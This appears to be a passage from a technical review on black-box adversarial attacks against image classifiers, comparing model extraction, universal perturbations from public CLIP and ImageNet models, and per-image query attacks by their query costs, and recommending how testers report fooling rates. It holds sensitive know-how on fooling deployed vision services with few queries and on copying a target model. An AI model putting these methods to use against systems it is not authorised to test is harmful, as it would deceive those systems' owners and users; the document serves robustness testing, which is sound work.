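Proxies with 25 classes and separate photographs caused 81% to 93% of the drop that proxies with the target's own classes and data caused, a gap of 4 to 14 points. If extraction mainly makes up for missing data, it could not have added much more than that here. But it might add more, because an extracted proxy learns to copy the target itself, which even a proxy with the same training data does not do.

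Adding networks and classes usually helped, but with the four networks in the bottom row, 14 classes worked better than 25. Adding ResNet-34 to the three networks above it increased the drop by 21 points with 14 classes but only 4 with 25. Jalwana and colleagues don't explain these jumps, and they give no error ranges, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

The conditions also favoured the tester. Fifteen of the 25 classes were on ImageNet's list, including the six that the researchers used to compute and test the patterns. ImageNet's photographs came from the web too, so the two collections probably look alike. All three targets belonged to families that also appeared among the proxies, and none was a transformer. The researchers do not state the perturbation budget, so readers cannot compare their percentages with results at 10/255.

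Jalwana and colleagues also reversed the experiment, using ImageNet networks as proxies and their own small classifiers as targets. Accuracy fell by an average of 31% for two-class targets, 38% for those with 14 classes and 50% for those with 25. They conclude that two-class models are inherently more robust. But part of the difference may come from the measure, because a two-class model that guessed at random would still be right about half the time and so has less accuracy to lose. Testers should account for this before calling a target with only a few classes robust.

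### Adding the target's answers

Jalwana and colleagues then trained the proxy on the target's labels. As in active learning, they wanted query images close to the decision boundaries, but they made them by blending images from two classes.

Their simpler method takes a randomly weighted average of two photographs, for example 70% warplane and 30% tank. The target labels each blend, and the proxy trains on the labeled blends. Many of them look unnatural or lie far from any decision boundary, so the method needs a lot of them.

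Their other method uses an adversarially trained ResNet-18, which they trained on the downloaded pictures. Perturbations computed on such a network tend to look like real features of a class, so the blended images look more natural. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take an image that the target labels as one class, such as "aircraft carrier".
2. Use the ResNet-18 to compute a perturbation towards another class, such as "trailer truck", with a budget of up to 15/255.
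3. Send the result to the target. If the label has changed, try a weaker perturbation, and otherwise a stronger one, halving the remaining interval each time.
4. Stop after about six queries, when two versions of the image differ in strength by less than 5% but get different labels. The boundary lies between them.

The perturbations' average success rose by about 3.5% with 100,000 simple blends per class and by 5.1% with 10,000 images per class from the boundary search. Jalwana and colleagues say the boundary search needs ten times fewer queries, but they count only the images used for training. If every training image required its own search, the total would be about 60,000 queries per class, 40% fewer than the blends. If each search supplied two images, one from each side of the boundary, it would be about 30,000.

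Both gains are small for so many queries. If they are percentage points, they raised the drop from 20.5% to about 24% and 26%. In the table, using three two-class proxies instead of one raised it to 33.6% without any queries. The blends also gave the proxy many times more training images. The researchers report no control in which another model labelled the same blends, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra images rather than the target's answers.

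The experiment covered only two-class proxies, the weakest in the study. The target's predictions could help a 25-class proxy more, because it has many more boundaries to learn, but there is also less to gain, because perturbations trained on it already transfer much better. A two-class proxy learns the boundary between one class and all others, which a class-wise perturbation has to cross. However, the experiment did not test class-wise perturbations, because the generators were trained to change the proxy's predictions for all training images, not just those of one class.

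### One public CLIP model

The alternative to extraction that takes the least effort is to use a public model without further training. CLIP is a family of models trained on pictures from the web and their captions. Each model has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder, which does the same for a phrase. Training brings the embeddings of matching pictures and captions close together. CLIP can therefore classify pictures into classes it wasn't specifically trained on, by comparing each picture with phrases such as "a photo of a hen" and choosing the closest.

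In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) used a single CLIP model to compute targeted universal perturbations. Their method, UnivIntruder, needs the names of the target's classes and a set of public photographs, which don't have to show those classes. It sends no queries to the target while computing the perturbation.

Let E_I and E_T be the image and text encoders, y the class shown in a public photograph x, and k one of the target's classes. The method compares two directions:

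D_x = E_I(x + δ) − E_I(x) and D_k = E_T(k) − E_T(y)

D_x is the change that the pattern causes in the picture's embedding, and D_k is the change in the text embedding when the name y is replaced with k. For the chosen class t, the pattern δ should minimise

L = −log( exp(cos(D_x, D_t)) / Σ_k exp(cos(D_x, D_k)) )

The pattern should move the picture towards "hen" and away from every other class on the list. Using directions instead of embeddings reduces the influence of the photographs. If they all have a blue tint, the tint affects both E_I(x + δ) and E_I(x) and largely cancels out. The researchers also slightly rotated, shifted and rescaled the perturbed images during the optimisation, and covered random parts of them, so that the pattern would not depend on details of one model.

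The researchers tested the patterns on 23 ordinary ImageNet classifiers with a budget of 32/255, and the average targeted success rate was 67.14%. The 85% they emphasise is for MobileNet V2, the most vulnerable of the 23. The transformer Swin-S was the least vulnerable, at 27.54%. Success also varied with the target class. On a group of seven architectures, patterns for "hen" succeeded on 69.7% of images and those for "Labrador retriever" on 23.0%.

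These figures count only images that received the chosen label, a stricter test than a class-wise perturbation has to pass. In Xu and colleagues' tests of defences, three undefended ImageNet classifiers gave the chosen label to 71% to 83% of perturbed images and classified only 5% to 8% correctly. Even a targeted pattern from a public model can thus cause most of the misclassifications that a class-wise perturbation should cause, at least with this budget.

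The perturbation budget of 32/255 is large, and most of the ten volunteers in a study could see the pattern. Halving the budget to 16/255 lowered the average success rate on the seven architectures from 69.7% to 30.4%, and to 14.1% and 12.7% on the two transformer families. Class-wise perturbations usually have a budget of 10/255. Against adversarially trained targets on ImageNet, success rates were only 5.9% to 12.2% at 32/255.

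Xu and colleagues also compared their method, UnivIntruder, with an attack that generates a separate perturbation for each image. That attack reached 66.9% with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet as its proxy, close to UnivIntruder's 69.7%, but only 28.2% with CLIP as its proxy. So a public model that wasn't trained on the target's data can replace one that was, but only if the attack suits the model.

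### Choosing among many public models

A tester with no information about the target can also use many public models at once, hoping that a pattern that works on all of them will work on the target too. Computing gradients on every model at every step is slow, so recent methods use only a few at a time. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), choosing four of 20 public models at each step raised transfer by 8.5% over existing attacks with the same amount of computation.

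Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, applied this idea to universal perturbations. They collected 16, 32 or 64 public CLIP models and optimised a pattern to make the embedding of the perturbed image as different as possible from that of the clean one. At each step, the method uses the quarter of the models with the highest scores:

score_i = R_i + √(2 ln n / n_i)

R_i is a running average of the loss on model i, which is high when the pattern still has little effect on that model. In the second term, n_i is the number of times the method has selected model i, and n is the total number of selections across all models. This term is larger for models that the method has rarely selected. The method therefore concentrates on the models that the pattern affects least, while still selecting the others.

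The targets were nine other CLIP models, which classified ImageNet photographs by comparing them with the class names. With a budget of 12/255, a pattern computed on one model removed 31.2% of their accuracy. Patterns computed on 16, 32 and 64 models removed 56.0%, 62.8% and 63.4%. Most of the gain came from the first 16 models, and going from 32 to 64 added almost nothing on ImageNet. With those same numbers of models, patterns aimed at a chosen description succeeded on 50.1%, 56.0% and 57.2% of images.

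Variety seems to matter more than the selection rule, so a tester could probably choose at random and lose little. Across eight image collections, the pool of 16 models reduced accuracy by an average of 69.2% with the rule and 66.9% with random selection, compared with 48.4% for a single model.

Huang and colleagues attacked CLIP models and larger systems built on them, not ordinary classifiers trained on a fixed set of classes. The proxy and target had therefore learned in much the same way, though often from different data. An ordinary classifier may respond less to these patterns. Xu and colleagues showed that patterns from CLIP can transfer to ordinary classifiers, but with much larger budgets. In the opposite direction, an earlier attack that used three ordinary ImageNet classifiers as proxies removed 30.9% of the CLIP models' accuracy, about as much as the pattern from one CLIP model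 did.

In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) show how much can depend on the choice of public model. They trained 60 deepfake detectors, which decide whether a picture of a face is real or manipulated, using six architectures, two kinds of pre-training and five sets of training data. They then attacked each detector with per-image perturbations computed on all the other detectors, with a budget of 8/255.

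The two attacks benefited most from different similarities between the proxy and the target. With one, transfer was 22 percentage points higher when the two models had the same architecture. With the other, it was 21 points higher when they had the same pre-training and 19 points higher when they had the same training data. A tester who matches only one of these may gain a lot or very little, depending on the attack.

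On average, a perturbation from another detector succeeded on only 7.2% of images with one attack and 19.5% with the other. But the rate was 64.5% when Mamede and colleagues counted an image as fooled if a perturbation from any proxy fooled the target, excluding proxies with the target's architecture or its complete training data. A test with one arbitrary proxy can therefore be weak. However, by the study's design, each image had 60 or 80 candidate perturbations, and a tester would have to query the target to learn which of them works.

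This search would take fewer queries with universal perturbations, because the tester can compare the candidates on a small set of images and use the best one for all others. Comparing 30 candidates on 20 images, for example, takes 600 queries. This may be a better use of a small query budget than training a proxy, although none of these studies compared the two.

### When the target's answers are still worth having

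UnivIntruder works well only if the tester knows the target's classes. When Xu and colleagues left out the names of all classes except the chosen one, success on a ResNet fell from 77.6% to 20.4%. The names can be approximate, since replacing them with looser descriptions lowered success by at most five points. A tester who doesn't have the class list could collect most of it by sending varied images to the target and noting the labels, which would probably take far fewer queries than extraction.

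Class names are of little use if the classes are private. CLIP may link the word "hen" to the right images, but not an employee's name or a company's own product code. Xu and colleagues tested this with a classifier for the faces of 83 public figures, where text descriptions worked poorly. Replacing the descriptions with four pictures of each person, or 332 in total, raised success above 90%. These pictures came from the target's training data, and the researchers reshaped the pattern to fit each face, so a tester with other photographs and a fixed pattern might do worse. If the tester has suitable photographs but does not know their labels, a few hundred queries to the target could supply them, and training a whole proxy might not be necessary.

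Unusual images are a better reason for extraction, but only if no public model covers them. In their survey, Oliynyk and colleagues note that the availability of pre-trained models differs between fields, and they recommend treating it as one of the factors that determine an attack's strength.

Microscope images of tissue look very different from ImageNet photographs, but hospitals and companies have published large models trained on them. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) computed a universal perturbation on one of these models from 900 images in about 13 minutes. Without any queries, and with a budget of 20/255, the perturbation lowered the accuracy of classifiers built on two other models from 97.2% to 25.5% and from 96.4% to 48.7%. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect.

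All the models in this study were vision transformers trained on similar images, which probably helped the pattern transfer. When the researchers applied it to tissue images from another collection, accuracy fell by only about 20%. They also computed a separate pattern for each tissue type. These patterns lowered accuracy from 97.4% to 29.8% on new images of that type, but accuracy fell to 1.4% on the images used to compute them. The gap suggests that class-wise patterns can overfit, which a tester with few images per class should check for. Wang and colleagues report no transfer results for the class-wise patterns.

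The case for extraction is therefore strongest when both the images and the classes are specific to the target's owner, such as X-ray scans of machine parts sorted by internal fault codes. Public models are unlikely to have learned these distinctions, and the target's outputs may be the only source of labels. Even then, the tester can start the proxy from public weights. Oliynyk and colleagues cite earlier work in which extraction became much less effective without them.

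Queries can also improve a perturbation directly, without a proxy that imitates the target. Xu and colleagues started from their universal pattern in an attack that changes each image step by step according to the target's labels. Against a ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 16/255, this lowered the average number of queries per image from 10,522 to 2,350, and half the images needed no more than 12. The final perturbation differs for each image, so the result does not measure universal transfer, but it shows that a public model and queries to the target can complement each other.

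None of these studies compared patterns from an extracted proxy with patterns from public models on the same target and under the same query budget. A tester can make this comparison on a small scale by first trying patterns from a few public models, at one query per perturbed image. If those fail, the public models may not cover the target's classes, which extraction might fix. Or the target may have been adversarially trained, in which case copying its answers on ordinary images may not help.

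## Counting queries against attacks on single images

A tester can also attack the target without a trained proxy. A query-based per-image attack sends altered copies of one image to the target, uses each output to choose the next alteration, and stops when the label changes. It then starts over on the next image. Extracting a proxy takes many queries up front but very few per image afterwards, so which method needs fewer queries depends mainly on how many images the tester wants to attack.

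### The break-even number of images

Let Q be the number of queries that extraction takes, N the number of images to attack, and q the average number of queries that a per-image attack spends on each of them. Let s_u be the share of images whose label the universal perturbation changes, and s_i the same share for the per-image attack. Each changed label then costs Q / (N · s_u) queries with extraction and q / s_i with the per-image attack. The costs are equal when

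N = Q · s_i / (q · s_u)

With fewer images the per-image attack is cheaper, and with more images extraction is.

For example, suppose Q = 45,000, the largest budget that Oliynyk and colleagues tried, s_u = 0.33, the rate at which Gupta and colleagues' ResNet-18 patterns fooled ResNet-50, and s_i = 0.9. The break-even is then about 25 images if the per-image attack needs 5,000 queries per image, and about 41,000 images if it needs three.

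These inputs come from different experiments and only illustrate the formula. The 45,000 queries were sent to networks with ten classes, while the 33% comes from two ImageNet networks, neither of them a copy of the other. A proxy for a 1,000-class network would probably need more queries, and its perturbations might transfer less well.

The next table shows how the break-even point changes with Q and s_u when q = 200 and s_i = 0.9. A fooling rate of 0.15 is about the highest that patterns from convolutional networks achieved on the transformer DeiT-B.

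| Extraction queries | s_u = 0.15 | s_u = 0.33 | s_u = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 150 | 68 | 38 |
| 45,000 | 1,350 | 614 | 338 |
| 450,000 | 13,500 | 6,136 | 3,375 |

N is the total number of images across all classes, because one extraction serves every class. To reach 614 images, a tester needs 62 per class with ten classes, but only one per class with all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

Halving Q lowers the break-even as much as doubling s_u does, and it is usually easier. In Oliynyk and colleagues' tests, cutting the budget from 45,000 to 5,000 queries lowered a ResNet-18 proxy's fidelity by about five points. By the formula, that cut lowers the break-even as long as the fooling rate stays above a ninth of its old value, or 3.7%. But random noise alone changes 8% to 10% of labels, so a pattern can have a lower break-even and still be no more effective than noise. The tester should first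 decide what fooling rate would count as a finding, then look for the way to reach it with the fewest queries.

The formula also leaves out the query that tests each perturbed image. A per-image attack's count already includes it, because the attack ends with the query that succeeds. Adding it to the universal side gives

N = Q · s_i / (q · s_u − s_i)

Counting test queries leaves the break-even point at 25 images when q = 5,000, but raises it from 41,000 to 450,000 when q = 3. Below q = 2.7 there is no break-even point, because a pattern that works on about a third of images needs about that many test queries per success. A per-image attack below this threshold would use fewer queries even if extraction required none.

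### What attacks on single images cost

Published query counts need one correction before they go into the formula. Most papers average only over the images on which the attack succeeded, although each failure uses up the whole allowance. If successes take m queries on average and the attack gives up after M, the cost per attempted image is

q = s_i · m + (1 − s_i) · M

*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) compares three attacks that use the target's scores. SimBA adds or subtracts randomly chosen directions, and Square Attack adds coloured squares at random places. The paper's own method, RIBA, builds a very small proxy for a single image by training a tiny network on the responses received so far to predict which perturbation will work. It runs this network many times between queries.

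In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that use only the classifier's predicted labels. The older method RayS moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount, reverses the direction for whole blocks of pixels, and keeps the reversals that bring the decision boundary closer. ADBA uses fewer queries by comparing two candidates with each other instead of measuring each one's distance to the boundary. The new method, DPAttack, starts from a better guess, a pattern built from image frequencies that networks tend to be sensitive to, and then reverses connected areas of that pattern.

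Both studies used ImageNet and a perturbation budget of 0.05, or 12.75/255. Krone and colleagues stopped after 10,000 queries per image, and Liu and colleagues after 5,000. The last two columns are calculated from their figures. The break-even comes from the simple formula, assuming Q = 45,000 and s_u = 0.33.

| Attack | Answers used | Target | Success (%) | Average queries, successes only | Queries per success, counting failures | Break-even (images) |
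|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | Scores | Inception-v3 | 84.8 | 1,567 | 3,360 | 41 |
| SimBA | Scores | ViT-B/16 | 80.4 | 1,154 | 3,592 | 38 |
| Square Attack | Scores | Inception-v3 | 99.6 | 221 | 261 | 522 |
| Square Attack | Scores | ViT-B/16 | 99.9 | 204 | 214 | 637 |
| RIBA | Scores | Inception-v3 | 99.2 | 239 | 320 | 427 |
| RIBA | Scores | ViT-B/16 | 100 | 311 | 311 | 438 |
| RayS | Labels | ResNet-50 | 100 | 522 | 522 | 261 |
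| ADBA | Labels | ResNet-50 | 100 | 249 | 249 | 548 |
| DPAttack | Labels | ResNet-50 | 100 | 180 | 180 | 758 |

For all of these attacks except SimBA, the break-even point is a few hundred images. Label-only access no longer seems to be much of an obstacle, since DPAttack needed fewer queries with labels alone than Square Attack did with full scores. But the two were run against different targets, so they can't be ranked from this table.

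Whether extraction saves queries depends heavily on which attack it is compared with. According to *FP-ZOO*, early methods such as ZOO, which estimates gradients from scores, and the label-only Boundary Attack could need hundreds of thousands of queries. At 200,000 queries per image, the example extraction would take fewer queries than attacking one image.

The published counts leave out the queries used for tuning. Krone and colleagues tuned RIBA on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and reported results on the same network, where RIBA needed 107 queries on average and Square Attack needed 147. The rival attacks ran with their suggested settings. On ImageNet, where Krone and colleagues kept almost all of RIBA's CIFAR-10 settings, RIBA needed more queries on average than Square Attack on both targets. A tester who has to tune an attack should do so on a local model.

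### Easy and hard images

The number of queries varies greatly from image to image, which the averages don't show. Square Attack's median on Inception-v3 was 31 queries, while its average was 221. The hardest 5% of images took 2,779 queries each and together accounted for more than half of all queries. DPAttack's median on ResNet-50 was 39. On a CLIP model that classified photographs of objects in unusual settings, its median was 103 and its average was 1,555.

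A tester who doesn't need to fool every image can avoid most of the queries by giving up early. With a limit of 50 queries per image, DPAttack changed 55% of ResNet-50's labels, and its successes took 23 queries on average. Including the queries used on failed images, it needed about 64 queries per success instead of 180, which raises the break-even from 758 images to about 2,100. The 55% success rate is still well above the 33% assumed for the universal pattern, although the per-image attack had a slightly larger perturbation budget.

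Liu and colleagues attacked four commercial image-labelling services and changed the top label of 75% to 100% of images, with about 20 queries on average. Such services often return several plausible labels for one image, so changing the top label may be a smaller error there than on ImageNet.

Attacks on adversarially trained targets take many more queries. On a robust CIFAR-10 network, RIBA succeeded on 18% of 100 images, with an average of 1,117 queries per success. Each failure used 10,000 queries, and including these raises the average to about 46,700 per success, more than the whole example extraction used. An attack with full access to the network's gradients also reached 18%, which suggests that most of the failures came from the network's robustness, not a lack of information. On an adversarially trained ImageNet network, DPAttack changed 48.5% of labels within 1,000 queries per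 image.

The universal pattern's success rate would probably fall against robust targets too, and nobody seems to have measured it for an extracted proxy, so these figures are not enough to conclude that extraction is the better choice against such targets. If both success rates fell by the same factor and q stayed the same, the break-even would not change.

### Pushing an image towards a chosen class

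The example with q = 5,000 corresponds to a targeted attack, which is harder because it has to produce one chosen class. Xu and colleagues report that label-only attacks of this kind take 5,000 to 50,000 queries. A class-wise perturbation only has to remove the correct label, so it is fairer to compare it with an untargeted attack that takes a few hundred queries. For a comparison between targeted attacks, s_u should be the success rate of a targeted universal perturbation. If that rate were 10%, the break-even at 5,000 queries would be 81 images instead of 25.

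Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, show why targeting a chosen class takes so many more queries. A label-only attack must first find a direction in which the image eventually receives the chosen label. Until then, each query returns some other label, which provides little information. The researchers constructed directions from the difference between the starting image and a second photograph, then followed each direction to see which labels appeared. On ImageNet, 10.1% of directions reached the chosen class when the second photograph came from that class, compared with 0.5% when it came from an unrelated class. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the rates were 38.7% and 21.5%.

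The method creates varied versions of photographs from the chosen class and uses one query to test each resulting direction before refining any of them. It had the highest success rate of six attacks at each of four limits between 500 and 5,000 queries per image. The tester needs at least one photograph that the target classifier already assigns to the chosen class.

*Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) puts practical query limits at a few hundred to a few thousand and tests its attack with fewer than 1,000. A limit on altered copies of one image restricts only the per-image attack. If the limit applied to the whole account, it would rule out a 45,000-query extraction but still allow per-image attacks on a handful of images.

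### Attacks guided by public proxies

The lowest query counts come from attacks that do most of their work on public models. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, presented such a method, BASES, which uses the target's answers only to decide how much weight each public model should have:

1. Collect 20 public networks and give each the same weight.
2. Compute a perturbation for the image that minimises the weighted sum of the networks' attack losses.
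3. Send the perturbed image to the target, and stop if the attack has succeeded.
4. Otherwise, raise the weight of one network slightly and compute a new perturbation, then do the same with a slightly lower weight. Send both results to the target and keep the weights that worked better.
5. Repeat the last step with the next network.

The BASES search adjusts only 20 numbers, compared with 150,528 pixel values, so it needs few queries. On three ImageNet classifiers with a perturbation budget of 16/255, BASES produced a chosen class for 95.9% to 99.7% of images, with an average of 1.8 to 3.0 queries. The two strongest competing methods needed 70 to 101 queries for success rates of 85% to 95%. When any wrong label counted as success, BASES succeeded on 99.8% to 100% of images with an average of 1.2 queries.

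The averages seem to cover only successes. On VGG-19, 4.1% of images failed after about 50 queries each, and including them would have produced a much larger spread than the paper reports. It would also raise the VGG-19 average from three queries per image to about five. This hardly changes the comparison with extraction. The untargeted attack needs at most about 1.3 queries per success, and a class-wise pattern that works on a third of images needs three in test queries alone.

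BASES gets much of its success from ordinary transfer. On VGG-19, the first query, made with equal weights on the public models, produced the chosen class for 54% of images, and searching over the weights raised this to 96%. Variety among the public models also matters, since results were clearly worse with four networks than with 20.

The method also works when the target returns only labels. Cai and colleagues ran the search against VGG-19, saved the perturbation from every round, and sent them in the same order to six other networks until one worked. They fooled five of the six on almost every image. Success on the sixth, a large vision transformer, rose from 18% with the first perturbation to 63% with the whole sequence. Only one of the 20 public models was a transformer.

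JAD, an attack by Li and colleagues, has similarly low query counts. It changed the label of every test image on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with 3.29 queries on average, compared with 244 for RayS in the same experiment. The paper's text and pseudocode give inconsistent descriptions of the attack. In the text, the attack queries the target on several candidates at every step of the image generator, which would take many more than three queries. In the pseudocode, it searches using the proxies and queries the target only once per round to check the result, which fits the reported count better.

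Attacks of this kind use fewer queries but more computing time. With 20 networks, BASES took about 18 seconds on a 2018 graphics card to prepare each query. At three queries per image, 1,000 images would take about 15 hours, whereas adding a finished universal pattern to 1,000 images takes almost no time.

They also depend on public models that know the target's classes. All 20 of Cai and colleagues' networks were trained on ImageNet, as were the targets. The researchers list the need for a varied collection of models as a limitation outside image classification, but it would apply equally to an image classifier with private classes. The three-query attack is unavailable against such a classifier. The remaining options are extraction, Square Attack and the label-only methods, and extraction uses fewer queries than the others only when the attacker has hundreds of images to perturb.

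### Searching for a universal pattern on the target itself

A tester can also skip the proxy and search for a universal perturbation directly on the target. *You Only Query Once* (Willmott, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) describes its attacks as the first to do this entirely through queries. The attacks used each image only once or twice, because the classifier's owner can easily notice many near-copies of the same picture.

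Their two-query method estimates the slopes that a proxy would have supplied. It picks a direction z and a small step μ, adds both δ + μz and δ − μz to an image, and compares the target's losses L for the image's correct class:

slope along z ≈ ( L(x + δ + μz) − L(x + δ − μz) ) / 2μ

Averaging this over ten images gives the slope they share. After measuring several directions, the method moves δ according to the sign of the combined estimate and clips it to the budget, as in projected gradient ascent on a proxy.

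The one-query method draws 150 candidate patterns from a probability distribution, tries each on a different image, ranks them by the loss they cause, and shifts the distribution towards the better ones, all without estimating gradients.

Neither method could optimise 150,528 separate values with so few queries, so Willmott and colleagues optimised a small tile and repeated it across the image. The tile was 8 × 8 pixels (192 values) for the two-query method and 3 × 3 pixels (27 values) for the one-query method. A small tile makes the search easier but excludes many patterns that might work better.

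They tested both methods on five ImageNet networks with a perturbation budget of 12.75/255. Each attack used 40,000 images, so the two-query method could use up to 80,000 queries. For 10,000 images that the attack had not used, the table gives the share of correctly classified images whose label the pattern changed. Each figure is the median of five attacks.

| Target | One query per image (%) | Two queries per image (%) |
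|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.5 | 71.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 61.0 | 64.6 |
| VGG-16 | 67.5 | 76.9 |
| DenseNet-161 | 72.4 | 64.1 |
| Inception-v3 | 22.0 | 45.8 |

The success rates on four of the five networks are thus between 61% and 77%, for about as many queries as the example extraction. On ResNet-50, making two queries per image instead of one added only four percentage points. Fewer images might also have been enough. On handwritten digits, the two-query method reached 88.7% after 500 images and 90.3% after 60,000, though digits are much simpler and the perturbation budget was far larger.

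The next table compares the approaches, including every test query and failure. The targets are ResNet-50 networks, except for BASES, which targets the related ResNeXt-50. The figures are calculated from the separate studies.

| Approach | Perturbation budget | Queries per success, 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction, Q = 45,000 and s_u = 0.33 | 10/255 | 1,367 | 139 | 17 |
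| Universal search on the target, one query per image | 12.75/255 | 595 | 61 | 7 |
| Universal search on the target, two queries per image | 12.75/255 | 1,121 | 113 | 13 |
| DPAttack | 12.75/255 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| BASES, untargeted | 16/255 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Direct search's apparent advantage over extraction, more than a factor of two, is partly due to the figures being compared. The 33% comes from a formula that produces fairly weak patterns, and it was measured at a smaller perturbation budget. Direct search also needed the target's scores, whereas the 45,000 extraction queries returned only labels. Willmott and colleagues tried many combinations of settings to choose theirs, which would take more queries on a real target.

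Extraction compares better with direct search when the tester wants several patterns, because all patterns computed on a proxy come from the same recorded answers, while direct search starts again for each one. If direct search took 40,000 queries for every class-wise pattern and each pattern changed 67% of labels, the example extraction would need fewer queries per success once the tester wanted patterns for three or more classes. No one appears to have measured how many queries direct search needs for class-wise patterns. Willmott and colleagues' patterns are for all classes together, which is enough for a tester who only wants to know whether some universal pattern exists.

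Direct search for targeted universal perturbations takes too many queries to be practical. Against ResNet-50, the two-query method took 4 million queries for each chosen class and succeeded on 51.9% of images for "terrapin", 44.5% for "ocarina" and 51.3% for "panpipe". The one-query method took 40 million queries to reach 20.6% for "ocarina". The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 66% on ImageNet with two queries per image, but its detailed results don't support this. The closest figure in them is an average of 66.8% for handwritten digits.

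Small tiles generally failed for this task, and the two-query method needed one with 3,072 values, 16 times as many as before. Willmott and colleagues call their own number of queries impractical. Making patterns for ten chosen classes would take 40 million queries, almost 900 times as many as the example extraction. That single extraction would supply patterns for all ten classes, though perhaps with lower success rates.

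Success also varied greatly with the chosen class. On CIFAR-10, the two-query method made the classifier label 83.5% of images as frogs but only 14.0% as horses. A direct search that fails for one class is therefore weak evidence that the classifier resists targeted patterns in general.

### Universal search with labels alone

Willmott and colleagues' methods compare losses, so they need the classifier's scores. If the classifier returns only labels, the tester has to add each candidate perturbation to many images and count how many labels change. For a perturbation that changes about 30% of labels, the rate measured on 100 images has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, so a small improvement is hard to distinguish from chance. Reusing the same images for every candidate reduces this noise, but the perturbation may then overfit to those images.

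Label-only universal attacks get around the problem by searching fewer patterns. One such attack needs few images and uses only stripe-like textures, to which the early layers of convolutional networks are sensitive.

Much of the newer research on gradient-free search for universal perturbations uses the problem to test optimisation methods. For instance, *Population-based variance-reduced evolution over stochastic landscapes* searches for a universal perturbation against a CIFAR-10 network, using 1,000 images and the network's output probabilities. It penalises large changes instead of setting a strict limit on perturbation size, so its results are hard to compare with fooling rates measured at a limit of 10/255.

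### Trying the universal pattern first

A tester who already has a universal pattern can try it on each image and run a per-image attack only where it fails. This takes an average of 1 + (1 − s_u) · q queries per image. With s_u = 0.33 and DPAttack's 180 queries, the average is about 122, which is 58 fewer than with DPAttack alone. An extraction that took 45,000 queries would therefore reduce the total only if the tester attacked more than about 770 images.

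That calculation assumes that the images on which the pattern fails are no harder to attack than the rest, but they probably are. If the pattern worked only on the easiest third of images, DPAttack would have needed at most its median of 39 queries for each of those. The pattern would then save no more than about 12 queries per image, and the attacker would need at least 3,800 images to save as many queries as extraction uses.

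A pattern trained on a public model avoids this problem because it needs only one test query per image. If the per-image attack starts from the pattern, as in Xu and colleagues' experiment, the pattern can also help on images whose label it did not change by itself.

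## Measuring success and finding the cause of failure

The studies compared above define success differently and assume different access to the target, so a tester should report enough detail for readers to compare the result with others. The tester should also run enough controls to explain a low success rate.

### What to report

To interpret a fooling rate, a reader needs to know:

- what the target returned for each query (a label, some scores or all of them), and how many queries the whole test took, including those for tuning
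- the perturbation budget ε and the scale it refers to
- the architecture of the proxy and, if the owner discloses it, of the target
- how much the proxy's training data overlap with the target's
- the proxy's fidelity, and which images the tester measured it on
- the results for each class, on images that the tester used neither to train the proxy nor to compute the perturbations.

Suya and colleagues classify data overlap as none, partial or complete by comparing the kinds of image and the sets of classes, not individual files. A proxy trained on new photographs from the same source, with the same classes, still has complete overlap. Most published transfer rates come from this favourable case, and Jalwana and colleagues' proxies did worse without complete overlap.

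A report should name the version of a network's weights as well as its architecture, because two reports on "ResNet-50" may describe different networks. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), who benchmark more than 100 transfer attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, point out that a widely used software library has updated its ResNet weights and that the new ones are more robust.

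The benchmark also recommends saving perturbed images as PNG or JPG files before testing them, because several studies tested unrounded pixel values that these files cannot store. PNG stores whole pixel values exactly, so it preserves a pattern of +10s and −10s except where adding the pattern pushes a pixel value below 0 or above 255. JPG compression changes the pattern, so JPG is the right choice only if the target normally receives JPG files.

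### One set of predictions, several success rates

Suppose a tester adds a pattern against "violin" to 100 photographs of violins. The table shows invented counts of the target's labels.

| Label without the pattern | Label with the pattern | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Violin | Violin | 45 |
| Violin | Flute | 25 |
| Violin | Another wrong label | 10 |
| Wrong, but not flute | The same wrong label | 8 |
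| Wrong, but not flute | Violin | 4 |
| Wrong, but not flute | Flute | 5 |
| Wrong, but not flute | A different wrong label | 3 |

These 100 pairs of labels give at least six results:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate with the pattern | (100 − 49) / 100 | 51% |
| Fooling rate | (25 + 10 + 4 + 5 + 3) / 100 | 47% |
| Fooling rate among correctly classified images | (25 + 10) / 80 | 44% |
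| Drop in accuracy, relative to the original accuracy | (80 − 49) / 80 | 39% |
| Drop in accuracy | 80% − 49% | 31 points |
| Targeted success for "flute" | (25 + 5) / 100 | 30% |

The target misclassified four images without the pattern but classified them correctly with it. The fooling rate counts these as successes, while the drop in accuracy subtracts them. The error rate includes 16 images that the target misclassified both with and without the pattern. For a class-wise perturbation, the 44% seems the best main result, because it measures how often the pattern stops the target from recognising a violin it would otherwise recognise. Reporting the original accuracy alongside it lets readers work out some of the other measures.

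The error rate can be especially misleading when the target makes many mistakes without any attack. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, which uses the error rate throughout, all 27 attacks in one category scored between 39.7% and 49.7% on an adversarially trained target, but between 7.5% and 68.4% on an ordinary transformer. The adversarially trained network probably misclassified almost 40% of the images before any attack, so a score of 40% on that network may mean that the attack had no effect.

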